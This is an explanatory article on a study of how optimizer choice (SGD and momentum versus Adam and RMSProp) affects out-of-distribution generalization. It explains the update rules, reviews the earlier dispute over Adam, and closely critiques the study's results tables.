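# Ioannis Mitliagkas and colleagues on how the choice of optimizer affects out-of-distribution generalization

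## Optimizers, distribution shift and the earlier dispute over Adam

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its errors on a set of examples become small. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient, which measures how fast the error would grow if each weight increased. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained over 20,000 models to test whether the choice of optimizer affects how well a trained network handles data unlike its training data. They found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its close relatives usually did better on such data than the popular optimizers Adam and RMSProp, although the two families did about equally well on data similar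 to the training data.

The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Most of its eight authors are at institutions in Montreal and Japan. According to his Mila profile, the last author, Ioannis Mitliagkas, is an associate professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and works part-time at Google DeepMind. His home page says that Hiroki Naganuma joined his group as a doctoral student in 2020 and that Kartik Ahuja spent 2021 and most of 2022 there as a postdoctoral researcher.

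The study joins two lines of work that Mitliagkas had kept separate. In *Main research contributions*, a summary of his group's research, Mitliagkas (2021) put optimization under one heading and generalization, meaning performance on data not used in training, under another. The optimization part includes YellowFin, a momentum method that he credits with "empirically better generalization properties" than Adam. *YellowFin and the Art of Momentum Tuning* (Zhang and Mitliagkas, 2017) introduced the method, which sets the learning rate and momentum of SGD automatically during training. The paper's abstract is about speed and gives no figure for generalization. YellowFin needed up to 3.28 times fewer iterations than Adam, but was slower in the least favourable comparison. The generalization part of the summary describes work with Ahuja on the limits of prediction when the data change.

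### How the update rules differ

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\theta_t$ for their values after step $t$, and $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, which the program estimates from a small random batch of examples. SGD moves each weight against its gradient:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a positive number that the user chooses. Momentum SGD adds a memory of earlier steps, $u_t$:

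$$u_t = \gamma\, u_{t-1} + \eta\, g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - u_t$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous step carries over. The rule is plain SGD when $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady gradient builds up to steps ten times as long. Nesterov momentum is a variant that calculates the gradient at the point where the carried-over step would take the weights. SGD, momentum and Nesterov momentum all apply one learning rate to every weight, and together they form the family of non-adaptive optimizers.

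Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages; the usual values are 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early in training. Adam corrects for this by taking $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$, and then moves the weights:

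$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The division makes Adam adaptive by rescaling each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If all gradients became a hundred times larger, the numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor and the step would hardly change. When a gradient keeps flipping sign, $\hat m_t$ shrinks while $\hat v_t$ does not, so the step gets shorter. RMSProp, the other adaptive optimizer in the study, divides by a similar running average but has no correction for the start of training. Adam is still among the most commonly used optimizers in deep learning, according to the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025).

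Adam includes the constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero, and Kingma and Ba suggested setting it to $10^{-8}$. A large $\epsilon$ changes what kind of optimizer Adam is, and much of the dispute depends on this effect. For example, suppose weight A has a steady gradient of 0.001 and weight B has a steady gradient of 1. With a steady gradient $g$, Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square settle at $g$ and $g^2$, so its step is $\eta\, g/(|g| + \epsilon)$.

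| Rule | Step of weight A | Step of weight B | B's step divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $1.00\,\eta$ | $1.00\,\eta$ | 1 |
| Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$ | $0.50\,\eta$ | $1.00\,\eta$ | 2 |
| Adam, $\epsilon = 100$ | $0.00001\,\eta$ | $0.0099\,\eta$ | 990 |
| SGD | $0.001\,\eta$ | $1\,\eta$ | 1,000 |

At the default setting, Adam moves both weights by about the learning rate, although one gradient is a thousand times the other. With the constant in the denominator set to $10^{-3}$, weight A moves half as far as weight B. At 100, the constant is much larger than the gradients, and the steps differ by nearly the same factor as under SGD. They are also about a hundred times smaller than SGD's, but the user can compensate by raising the learning rate.

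### Familiar data, unfamiliar data and two ways to train

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-back data from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share on data whose distribution differs. A network can score well on the first and badly on the second, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate with cows and camels in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most photographs of cows have green pasture in the background, and most photographs of camels have sand. A network can classify nearly all of them correctly by separating green pictures from beige ones, including held-back photographs from the same collection, but it will then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not, or in reverse, at test time. The same problem occurs in medical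 imaging. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that relied on where an image came from rather than on the state of the lungs.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), does nothing to discourage this. It pools all the training data and minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example. A cause $X_1$ produces an outcome $Y$, which equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome produces an effect $X_2$, which equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$ these are about 0.09 and 0.91; with $\sigma^2 = 20$, about 0.05 and 0.95. ERM on a pool of the two datasets therefore relies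 almost entirely on the effect, and its predictions become badly wrong when something else alters $X_2$. A rule that puts weight 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect fits the training data less well, but changes in $X_2$ do not affect its predictions.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is their attempt to make a network find rules of that second sort. It needs training data in separate groups, or environments, such as photographs from different countries. The idea is to look for an internal representation of the data on top of which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. Solving that exactly would mean solving one optimization problem inside another, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

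$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

$R^e(\Phi)$ is the average loss of the network $\Phi$ in environment $e$. The dummy factor $w$ multiplies the network's output and is fixed at 1. If changing $w$ slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient with respect to $w$ is not zero there, and the penalty grows. The user chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the penalty; at $\lambda = 0$ only the ordinary losses remain. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that IRM depends on the spurious correlation varying between environments while the useful one stays the same. For example, IRM could penalize reliance on the background if 80% of the cows stood on grass in one country and 90% in another, but not if the share were the same everywhere.

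ERM and IRM specify what training should minimize, but not how to minimize it. A large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well, and the optimizer can affect which of them training reaches. This is why the choice of optimizer might matter for OOD accuracy, and the older argument about Adam began from the same point.

### The dispute over Adam

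Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, argued that adaptive optimizers generalize worse, and built a problem on which they fail outright. The model is a linear classifier with more weights than training examples. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, with $+1$ somewhat more common. The first feature of every example equals its label and is the only feature that helps classify new data. Two further features always equal 1, and each remaining feature occurs in only one example.

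At the start of training, when all weights are zero, the gradient for the first feature has size $n$, the number of examples, because every example pushes its weight the same way. For the two constant features, the positive and negative examples partly cancel, and for a unique feature the size is 1. SGD takes steps in proportion to these sizes and reaches a solution that classifies all new data correctly unless positive examples are scarce. An adaptive optimizer rescales the gradients to remove these differences, so all the weights that matter end up with the same magnitude $\tau$. A new example with label $y$ then gets the score $\tau(y + 2)$, which is positive for either label. The classifier therefore labels every new example positive, and its error rate can be arbitrarily close to one half. The new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so this is a failure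 of in-distribution generalization.

Wilson and colleagues then compared optimizers on four tasks with real data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SGD had the lowest test error of the non-adaptive optimizers, at 7.65%, and RMSProp had the lowest of the adaptive ones, at 9.60%. That is a large gap for this dataset, but the differences were smaller in some other experiments. In one of their two experiments on parsing sentences, SGD scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11, and in predicting the text of *War and Peace*, RMSProp came close behind SGD. They tuned only the learning rate and its decay schedule, and left $\epsilon$ at its default.

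Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) ran a broader benchmark in *Descending through a Crowded Valley* and found no overall winner, because the ranking changed from task to task. They tested fifteen optimizers on eight problems, with four tuning budgets and four learning-rate schedules, for a total of 53,760 training runs. Nesterov momentum often beat Adam at classifying images, RMSProp consistently did best at predicting text, and Adam was competitive throughout. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning one. Schmidt and colleagues did not tune $\epsilon$ either, explaining that they considered Adam with a tunable $\epsilon$ a different optimizer because it can approximate SGD.

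Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, had made that observation the centre of their case. They proved that Adam contains momentum SGD as a limit. Set $\beta_1 = \gamma$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, and let the learning rate grow in proportion to $\epsilon$, with an adjustment for Adam's early correction. Adam's step then becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{m_t}{|g_t|/\epsilon + 1}$$

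As $\epsilon$ grows, $|g_t|/\epsilon$ goes to zero and Adam's step becomes that of momentum SGD, so with enough tuning Adam can never do worse than momentum SGD. In their experiments on image and language tasks, it never did, within the margin of error. The best values of $\epsilon$ across four of the tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude.

They also reran Wilson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. Tuning the learning rate alone reproduced the gap, but once they tuned momentum and $\epsilon$ as well, all the optimizers reached nearly the same test error. However, according to the appendix, the final search range for Adam's $\epsilon$ in that experiment ran from $10^6$ to $10^{10}$. In the two-weight example above, $\epsilon = 100$ was already enough to make Adam behave almost like SGD. At $10^6$, Adam is effectively momentum SGD, so the fact that it caught up is little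 evidence about adaptive steps.

Choi and colleagues have stronger evidence than that, however. In their own code, with $\epsilon$ left at Wilson and colleagues' setting, a more careful search over learning-rate schedules closed the gap. On a Transformer language model, Adam also reached the target error in only 60% as many steps as momentum SGD, which it could hardly have done by behaving like momentum SGD. Given these results, the in-distribution case against Adam looks weak, at least for users able to do the tuning.

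All three groups measured accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training data. The containment argument does not carry over as easily to shifted data, because it covers only the quantity the user tunes for. Someone who picks $\epsilon$ by in-distribution accuracy has no guarantee about OOD accuracy, even if some value of $\epsilon$ would have matched momentum SGD there too. According to Naganuma and colleagues, earlier work on optimizers under distribution shift had searched few settings and dealt mainly with adversarial noise, meaning small changes to an input designed to fool a network. For their own comparison, they accepted that Adam with unlimited $\epsilon$ could not do worse than momentum SGD, and set that version aside as trivial. They varied $\epsilon$ more widely than is usual in practice but kept it small enough, in their judgement, for Adam to remain adaptive.

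## The comparison of 20,000 models: design and results

Naganuma and colleagues compared three non-adaptive optimizers (SGD, momentum SGD and Nesterov momentum) with two adaptive ones (RMSProp and Adam). They trained networks on ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in a known way. They then measured each network's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

### What changes in each dataset

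Seven of the datasets belong to DomainBed, a collection of image tests from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). In domain generalization, a network learns from several sources of data, called domains, and is then tested on a domain that was absent from training. The other three are the Backgrounds Challenge, also made up of images, and two text datasets from the WILDS collection.

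| Dataset | Task | What differs at test time | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Tell low handwritten digits from high ones | Link between colour and label | Small CNN |
| Rotated MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | Angle of rotation | Small CNN |
| PACS | Sort images into 7 classes | Style (art, cartoon, photograph, sketch) | ResNet-50 |
| VLCS | Sort photographs into 5 classes | Source collection | ResNet-50 |
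| Office-Home | Sort images into 65 classes | Style | ResNet-50 |
| Terra Incognita | Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera location | ResNet-50 |
| DomainNet | Sort images into 345 classes | Style | ResNet-50 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | Sort photographs into 9 classes | Background | ResNet-50 |
| Amazon-WILDS | Predict star ratings from product reviews | Reviewers | DistilBERT |
| CivilComments-WILDS | Detect toxic comments | Focus on the worst-served demographic group | DistilBERT |

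The small CNN (convolutional neural network) has four layers. ResNet-50 is a standard image network with 50 layers, and DistilBERT is a compact language model. Naganuma and colleagues tried a second network on two of the datasets, ResNet-20 on Colored MNIST and a Vision Transformer on PACS, for a total of twelve tasks. They compared only momentum SGD and Adam on these two extra tasks and on the Backgrounds Challenge, where each model took 256 GPU-hours to train.

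The datasets cover two kinds of shift defined in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data never covered, but the process that produces the data stays the same. For example, a network trained only on the cartoons, photographs and sketches in PACS may be tested on its art images. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation in the training data changes or reverses at test time.

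Colored MNIST is a pure example of correlation shift. The digits are red or green, and 15% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so that colour can predict the label better than shape does in training. In the test data, the correlation between colour and label is reversed. A network that relies on colour can score about 90% in training and 10% on the test, while one that relies on shape would score about 85% on both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that in the other six DomainBed datasets, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they map to labels.

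The Backgrounds Challenge tests for the problem with cows and pastures. Networks train on ordinary photographs, and the OOD test places objects from such photographs on random backgrounds from other images, so the background carries no information about the label. *Noise or Signal* (2020), which introduced the test, found that networks can classify accurately from the background alone, and that they make mistakes when the background does not match the object.

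*WILDS* (2020) collects distribution shifts from practical applications. Toxicity classifiers tend to treat the mere mention of some groups as a sign of toxicity, so the score on CivilComments is worst-group accuracy. This is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one of eight demographic identities. A model with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. The Amazon score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, so the model is at least that accurate for about nine reviewers in ten.

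### Training and choosing the models

A comparison of optimizers is fair only if each one's settings have been tuned well. Naganuma and colleagues tuned them with Bayesian optimization. After each run, this method updates a statistical model of how the settings affect accuracy, then tries the settings that look most likely to improve it. The search covered the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), momentum and, for the adaptive optimizers, their decay rates and $\epsilon$, which stayed at or below $10^{-3}$. It included between 200 and 1,160 runs for each combination of optimizer and dataset, about 17,600 in all across the ten datasets.

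The program searched for high in-distribution accuracy without using out-of-distribution accuracy. Real users would have to do the same, because they have no data from the future test domain.

All runs on a dataset had the same length. Adaptive optimizers often reduce the training loss faster, so a fixed length might give them more time to overfit (fit accidents of the training data). To check this, Naganuma and colleagues compared the final models with models from earlier in the same runs. On PACS and Office-Home, stopping early made little difference to Adam's OOD accuracy, so extra training time does not seem to explain its results there.

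With hundreds of runs per optimizer, researchers need a rule for choosing which model to report. They can pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data pooled from the training domains (validation selection) or on the test domain itself (oracle selection). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard oracle selection as valid benchmarking, since it uses data that a real user would lack, and they allowed each method only 20 candidate models when they used it. Naganuma and colleagues applied both rules, but their main results table uses oracle selection over all their runs, so it shows the best OOD accuracy that any run of each optimizer reached.

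### The best models of each family

Non-adaptive optimizers did better on ten of the twelve tasks. The table below gives the best OOD accuracy for each optimizer family after ordinary training (ERM), sorted by the size of the non-adaptive lead.

| Task | Best non-adaptive (%) | Best adaptive (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments-WILDS | 60.07 (Nesterov) | 46.82 (Adam) | 13.25 |
| DomainNet | 62.24 (Nesterov) | 58.48 (Adam) | 3.76 |
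| Backgrounds Challenge | 80.09 (momentum) | 77.90 (Adam) | 2.19 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-20 | 33.50 (momentum) | 31.47 (Adam) | 2.03 |
| Amazon-WILDS | 54.66 (momentum, Nesterov) | 53.33 (RMSProp) | 1.33 |
| Office-Home | 65.01 (momentum) | 63.82 (Adam) | 1.19 |
| Terra Incognita | 63.21 (SGD) | 62.31 (RMSProp) | 0.90 |
| PACS, Vision Transformer | 91.80 (momentum) | 91.26 (Adam) | 0.54 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 89.55 (momentum) | 89.30 (Adam) | 0.25 |
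| VLCS | 99.43 (SGD, momentum) | 99.29 (RMSProp, Adam) | 0.14 |
| Rotated MNIST | 95.41 (momentum) | 96.40 (Adam) | −0.99 |
| Colored MNIST, small CNN | 40.56 (Nesterov) | 89.30 (RMSProp) | −48.74 |

Most of the leads are small. The median over the ten wins is about 1.3 points, and the lead on CivilComments is larger than the other nine combined. On Amazon, the five optimizers' scores take only three values, 1.33 points apart, and the lead is one such step. Each score also comes from the best of hundreds of runs, which partly reflects luck, so a gap of 0.14 or 0.25 points is weak evidence that one optimizer is better.

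The count of ten is more reliable than the individual leads. The non-adaptive family has three optimizers and the adaptive family two, so the non-adaptive family had more chances at a high score. But momentum SGD alone beats both RMSProp and Adam on the seven of those ten tasks where all five optimizers were tested, and it beats Adam on the other three. Oracle selection may even have helped Adam, which has more settings than SGD. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that oracle selection favours methods with more settings, because they offer more freedom to fit the test data.

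The one large lead is on CivilComments. In-distribution accuracy there was similarly high for both families, so the drop for Adam and RMSProp came from the worst-served groups. *WILDS* reports 56.0% on this dataset for DistilBERT trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. That score is an average over repeated runs, yet it is nine points above the best of the 554 Adam runs. Nesterov momentum would lead it by about four points. Naganuma and colleagues found that their Adam scores were higher than published ones, but the figures they list for this check cover only the DomainBed datasets. The published DomainBed scores are also averages from searches of 20 runs each, which the best of several hundred runs should beat anyway.

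### Comparing models with equal in-distribution accuracy

An optimizer might lead in OOD accuracy only because it fits the task better in general, since better training usually raises both in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Suppose the models from one optimizer score 95% in-distribution and 80% OOD, and those from another score 85% and 70%. More tuning might raise the second optimizer's scores to match the first's. But if both optimizers reach 95% in-distribution and the OOD scores are still 80% and 70%, general quality of training cannot explain the difference. The optimizers must have led to different solutions that score equally well in-distribution.

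Naganuma and colleagues made this comparison by sorting models into ten-percentage-point bins of in-distribution accuracy and averaging the OOD accuracy within each bin. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same logic to language models by statistically removing the effect of in-domain accuracy before comparing results on different OOD tests.

The highest bin matters most, because it holds the models that someone would actually use. Momentum SGD averaged 44.79% OOD accuracy there on CivilComments, against 23.55% for Adam. The figures were 78.58% and 70.86% on PACS, 74.98% and 69.14% on the Backgrounds Challenge, 60.38% and 57.74% on Office-Home, and 57.40% and 56.05% on DomainNet. On PACS the gap is nearly eight points, although the two best runs were only a quarter of a point apart. Adam could reach a good solution on PACS, but its typical well-fitting run generalized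 worse. (The study's count of 11 wins in 12 comes from a different comparison, which averages the ten best models under validation selection.)

The matching is rough, since two models in the same bin can differ by up to ten points in in-distribution accuracy. The spread within bins is also wide, with standard deviations of six to seven points for both optimizers on PACS. A smaller comparison on PACS matched the optimizers much more closely, with average in-distribution accuracy of 96.79% for momentum SGD and 96.78% for Adam. Their OOD accuracy still differed by about three points, averaging 87.03% and 83.94%.

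### Three relations between the two accuracies

The binned comparison depends on how OOD accuracy changes as in-distribution accuracy rises, and Naganuma and colleagues found three patterns. On PACS, each further gain in in-distribution accuracy adds more to OOD accuracy as the model gets closer to perfect in-distribution accuracy. They saw the same pattern on every domain generalization dataset except DomainNet, where the relation is linear. On CivilComments, OOD accuracy levels off while in-distribution accuracy continues to improve. The last stage of tuning can therefore raise OOD accuracy a lot on a dataset like PACS but very little on one like CivilComments.

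In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that, on many datasets, OOD accuracy was almost exactly a linear function of in-distribution accuracy. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of similar images, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. Changing the optimizer's settings moved models along the line but not off it. If this held everywhere, a comparison of models matched on in-distribution accuracy would find no difference in OOD accuracy between optimizers.

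Their lines are straight on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1, 97.7% into 2 and 99.9% into 3, so it stretches the region near 100%, where further gains are hard.

The shape of the relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy depends on the scale. Suppose OOD accuracy is always one probit unit below in-distribution accuracy, which gives a straight line on the probit scale. When in-distribution accuracy rises from 84.1% to 97.7%, OOD accuracy rises from 50% to 84.1%, or 2.5 points for every point gained. When in-distribution accuracy rises from 97.7% to 99.9%, OOD accuracy rises from 84.1% to 97.7%, or about six points for every point. On an ordinary scale this line would look like increasing returns, so a curve like the one for PACS need not contradict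 Miller and colleagues. Diminishing returns are harder to reconcile with their findings, because the probit scale stretches the in-distribution axis near the top and makes a curve that levels off at a middling OOD accuracy look even flatter. Naganuma and colleagues plotted their results on both scales and report that the relation is not always linear on the probit scale either.

The two studies mostly used different datasets, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation becomes linear on the probit scale for datasets without spurious correlations but stays curved for datasets with them. CivilComments, where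 mentions of a group act as a spurious feature, fits this account. The matched results also fit, at least for two datasets. The gap between momentum SGD and Adam was 1.4 points on DomainNet, where the relation is linear, and 21 points on CivilComments.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, that a straight-line relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can arise from pooling unlike test examples. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that datasets with this pattern lack the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. If so, results on datasets such as DomainNet reveal little about whether an optimizer keeps a network from relying on spurious features. Colored MNIST and CivilComments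 test this more directly. With the original networks, adaptive optimizers did much better than non-adaptive ones on Colored MNIST but much worse on CivilComments.

### Other training objectives

All the results so far are for ERM. Naganuma and colleagues repeated most of the experiments with IRM and describe the trend as similar. On PACS, they also tried two more objectives, VREx and CORAL, with momentum SGD and Adam. VREx penalizes differences in loss between the training domains, and CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features.

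| Objective | Momentum SGD, OOD accuracy (%) | Adam, OOD accuracy (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.03 ± 0.65 | 83.94 ± 0.88 | 3.09 |
| VREx | 85.70 ± 0.24 | 84.85 ± 1.88 | 0.85 |
| CORAL | 84.25 ± 1.35 | 84.10 ± 1.13 | 0.15 |
| IRM | 83.06 ± 0.32 | 83.05 ± 0.44 | 0.01 |

Momentum SGD is ahead of Adam in every row, but only its lead under ERM is clearly larger than the spread of the results. Under IRM and CORAL the gap nearly disappears, mainly because momentum SGD gets worse. It loses about four points when IRM replaces ERM, while Adam loses less than one. The gap may shrink because the penalties narrow the range of solutions that training can reach, so the choice of optimizer matters less, but an experiment with one dataset and two optimizers cannot establish that.

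ERM with momentum SGD is both the best and the simplest combination in the table. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found, using Adam, that carefully implemented ERM matches or beats specialized methods on DomainBed. Someone training with ERM and Adam on PACS would have gained about three points by switching to momentum SGD, but less than one by switching to the best of the three specialized objectives.

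## How far the study's own tables support its claim

Naganuma and colleagues support their claim mainly by counting wins across twelve tasks. The non-adaptive family wins 10 under oracle selection and 11 under validation selection. Their appendix has enough detail to redo the count in other ways and to compare just momentum SGD and Adam.

| Models compared | Wins for the best non-adaptive optimizer over the best adaptive one | Wins for momentum SGD over Adam |
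|---|---|---|
| Single best run, oracle selection | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Average of the ten best runs, oracle selection | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Average of the ten best runs, validation selection | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Average of all runs in the most accurate bin | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

The study's introduction attributes the 11 wins to a comparison of models with equal in-distribution accuracy. The last row comes closest to that comparison, and it shows 9 wins.

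The number of tasks favouring the non-adaptive family changes between rows only because of the two Colored MNIST tasks. Nine other tasks favour that family in all four rows, and Rotated MNIST favours the adaptive family in all four. Under validation selection, the five optimizers average between 9.84% and 10.40% on Colored MNIST with the small CNN. With ResNet-20, momentum SGD averages 11.00% and Adam 10.09%. A network that uses only colour scores about 10% on this test, so every optimizer failed, and the two wins that bring the total to 11 are not evidence that non-adaptive optimizers generalize better.

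Without Colored MNIST, the non-adaptive family wins nine of the ten remaining tasks. One win is very narrow, with momentum SGD averaging 90.28 ± 0.54 and Adam 90.05 ± 0.29 for the Vision Transformer on PACS. PACS also appears twice among the tasks, so it is safer to count datasets, as Naganuma and colleagues do on a poster about the study. That gives eight wins in nine. If each dataset were a fair coin toss between momentum SGD and Adam, momentum SGD would win at least eight about 2% of the time, so its lead in the count is unlikely to be pure luck. Its leads are also larger under validation selection than for the single best runs, ranging from 1.6 points on VLCS to 17.3 on CivilComments across the eight datasets, with a median of about 2.5.

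The study's text wrongly lists Rotated MNIST among the datasets where non-adaptive optimizers have higher OOD accuracy. Adam leads momentum SGD on this dataset by one point in the best runs and by 6.6 points in the most accurate bin.

Some of the tables are also inconsistent with each other. On CivilComments, the ten best SGD runs average 51.81%, but the best single SGD run scores 51.66%. On Amazon, the ten RMSProp runs with the highest OOD accuracy average 48.67%, but the ten with the highest validation accuracy average 50.93% on the same OOD test. Neither result is possible if the tables cover the same set of runs, so differences of about a percentage point between optimizers deserve little weight.

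### What happened on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST produced the largest gap in the study, and it favoured the adaptive optimizers, contrary to the claim. With the small CNN, the best Adam run reached 73.92% accuracy and the best RMSProp run 89.30%, against 34.23% for momentum SGD. Colour indicates the correct label for 80% or 90% of the digits in the training domains but only 10% in the test domain, while shape indicates it for 85% in every domain.

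Naganuma and colleagues explain the result as a lucky side effect of overfitting. SGD learned only the colour rule, while Adam went on to reach 100% accuracy on the training data. Neither colour nor shape can produce that score, so Adam must have memorized individual examples, including mislabelled ones. Their learning curves fit this account. In Adam's best runs, training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy stayed flat and test accuracy slowly improved, a pattern that doesn't appear in SGD's curves.

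But memorization can explain only part of the gap. A network that memorizes its training data and otherwise guesses would score about 50% on a two-class test. The network trained with Adam scored 73.92%, so it must have made some use of shape, or of colour with the association from training reversed. The RMSProp network scored 89.30%, above the 85% that a perfect shape rule could reach, so it must have used colour in reverse, which nothing in the training data would lead it to do. A network that swapped the two colours would score 90% on the test but only 10% to 20% in the training domains.

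There is some evidence that oracle selection picked out a network with the colours swapped. The ten best RMSProp runs average 52.82%, with a standard deviation of 6.21. If they included the record run, at 89.30%, the standard deviation would be at least 12, so that run cannot be among them. Elsewhere in the appendix, Naganuma and colleagues drop models that do no better than guessing in-distribution, and such a network would fail that test.

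Published results on Colored MNIST also depend heavily on which run is chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark gives 30.0% for Adam on the same test domain. The 73.92% figure is 44 points higher because it comes from a longer search with unrestricted access to test scores. Someone choosing by validation accuracy would get about 10% from either family of optimizers. Colored MNIST is therefore poor evidence for either Adam or SGD.

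### Seeds, schedules and other checks

In the comparison of closely matched models on PACS, momentum SGD led Adam by about three points, but a test of random seeds makes that lead look less secure. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights. With three seeds, momentum SGD scored 86.47%, 86.47% and 87.74%, while Adam scored 81.20%, 87.06% and 85.69%. One Adam run beat two of the three momentum runs. The averages differ by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, so three seeds are too few to establish a difference. The results suggest that Adam is less predictable on this dataset, which would matter to a user who trains only one model. On Amazon, Nesterov momentum led Adam by about one point over three seeds. Naganuma and colleagues report no seed test for CivilComments.

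They also tried four learning-rate schedules, which set how the learning rate changes during training. They ran each with and without warmup, a short initial phase in which the rate climbs from a low value. The table gives momentum SGD's lead over Adam in OOD accuracy.

| Schedule | Amazon (points) | CivilComments (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00 | 3.53 |
| Constant, warmup | 1.33 | 3.10 |
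| Cosine | 0.00 | 11.58 |
| Cosine, warmup | 0.00 | 11.35 |
| Linear (the default) | 2.67 | 10.87 |
| Linear, warmup | 0.00 | 12.14 |
| Multi-step | −1.33 | 3.53 |
| Multi-step, warmup | −2.66 | 7.31 |

On Amazon, momentum SGD wins under two of the eight schedules, Adam wins under two, and they tie under the other four. The default schedule favours momentum SGD most, so Amazon should not count as a win for it. On CivilComments, momentum SGD leads under all eight schedules. Its lead varies mostly because its own score ranges from 47.5% to 57.7%, while Adam's stays between 44.0% and 46.8%.

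Naganuma and colleagues kept the learning rate constant on the seven DomainBed datasets, so they did not test whether a schedule would change the results there. This matters because, in the older dispute over in-distribution accuracy, a better search over schedules was enough to close Adam's deficit on CIFAR-10.

The unequal numbers of runs are a smaller concern because they mostly favoured Adam. Adam had 699 runs on Office-Home against 200 for momentum SGD, 412 against 200 on PACS, and 1,137 against 515 on DomainNet. The best of many runs tends to beat the best of few, so momentum SGD won on these datasets despite a disadvantage. It had more runs than Adam only on Colored MNIST, where Adam did better.

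Early stopping made little difference to Adam on PACS and Office-Home, and on VLCS longer training was, if anything, more likely to help the adaptive optimizers than SGD. But the early-stopping check covers only four image datasets, including Colored MNIST, and leaves out CivilComments, where overfitting to the training data seems the most natural thing to suspect.

Naganuma and colleagues tried two newer optimizers on a small scale. AdamW averaged 53.33% on Amazon, the same as momentum SGD in that table, although they rank AdamW lower in their text. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for the point near the current weights where the loss is highest, and updates the weights using the gradient from that point. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. SAM scored 86.65% on PACS, against 87.03% for momentum SGD, and 54.0% on Amazon,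 slightly higher than any other optimizer. Neither experiment shows how AdamW would do on CivilComments.

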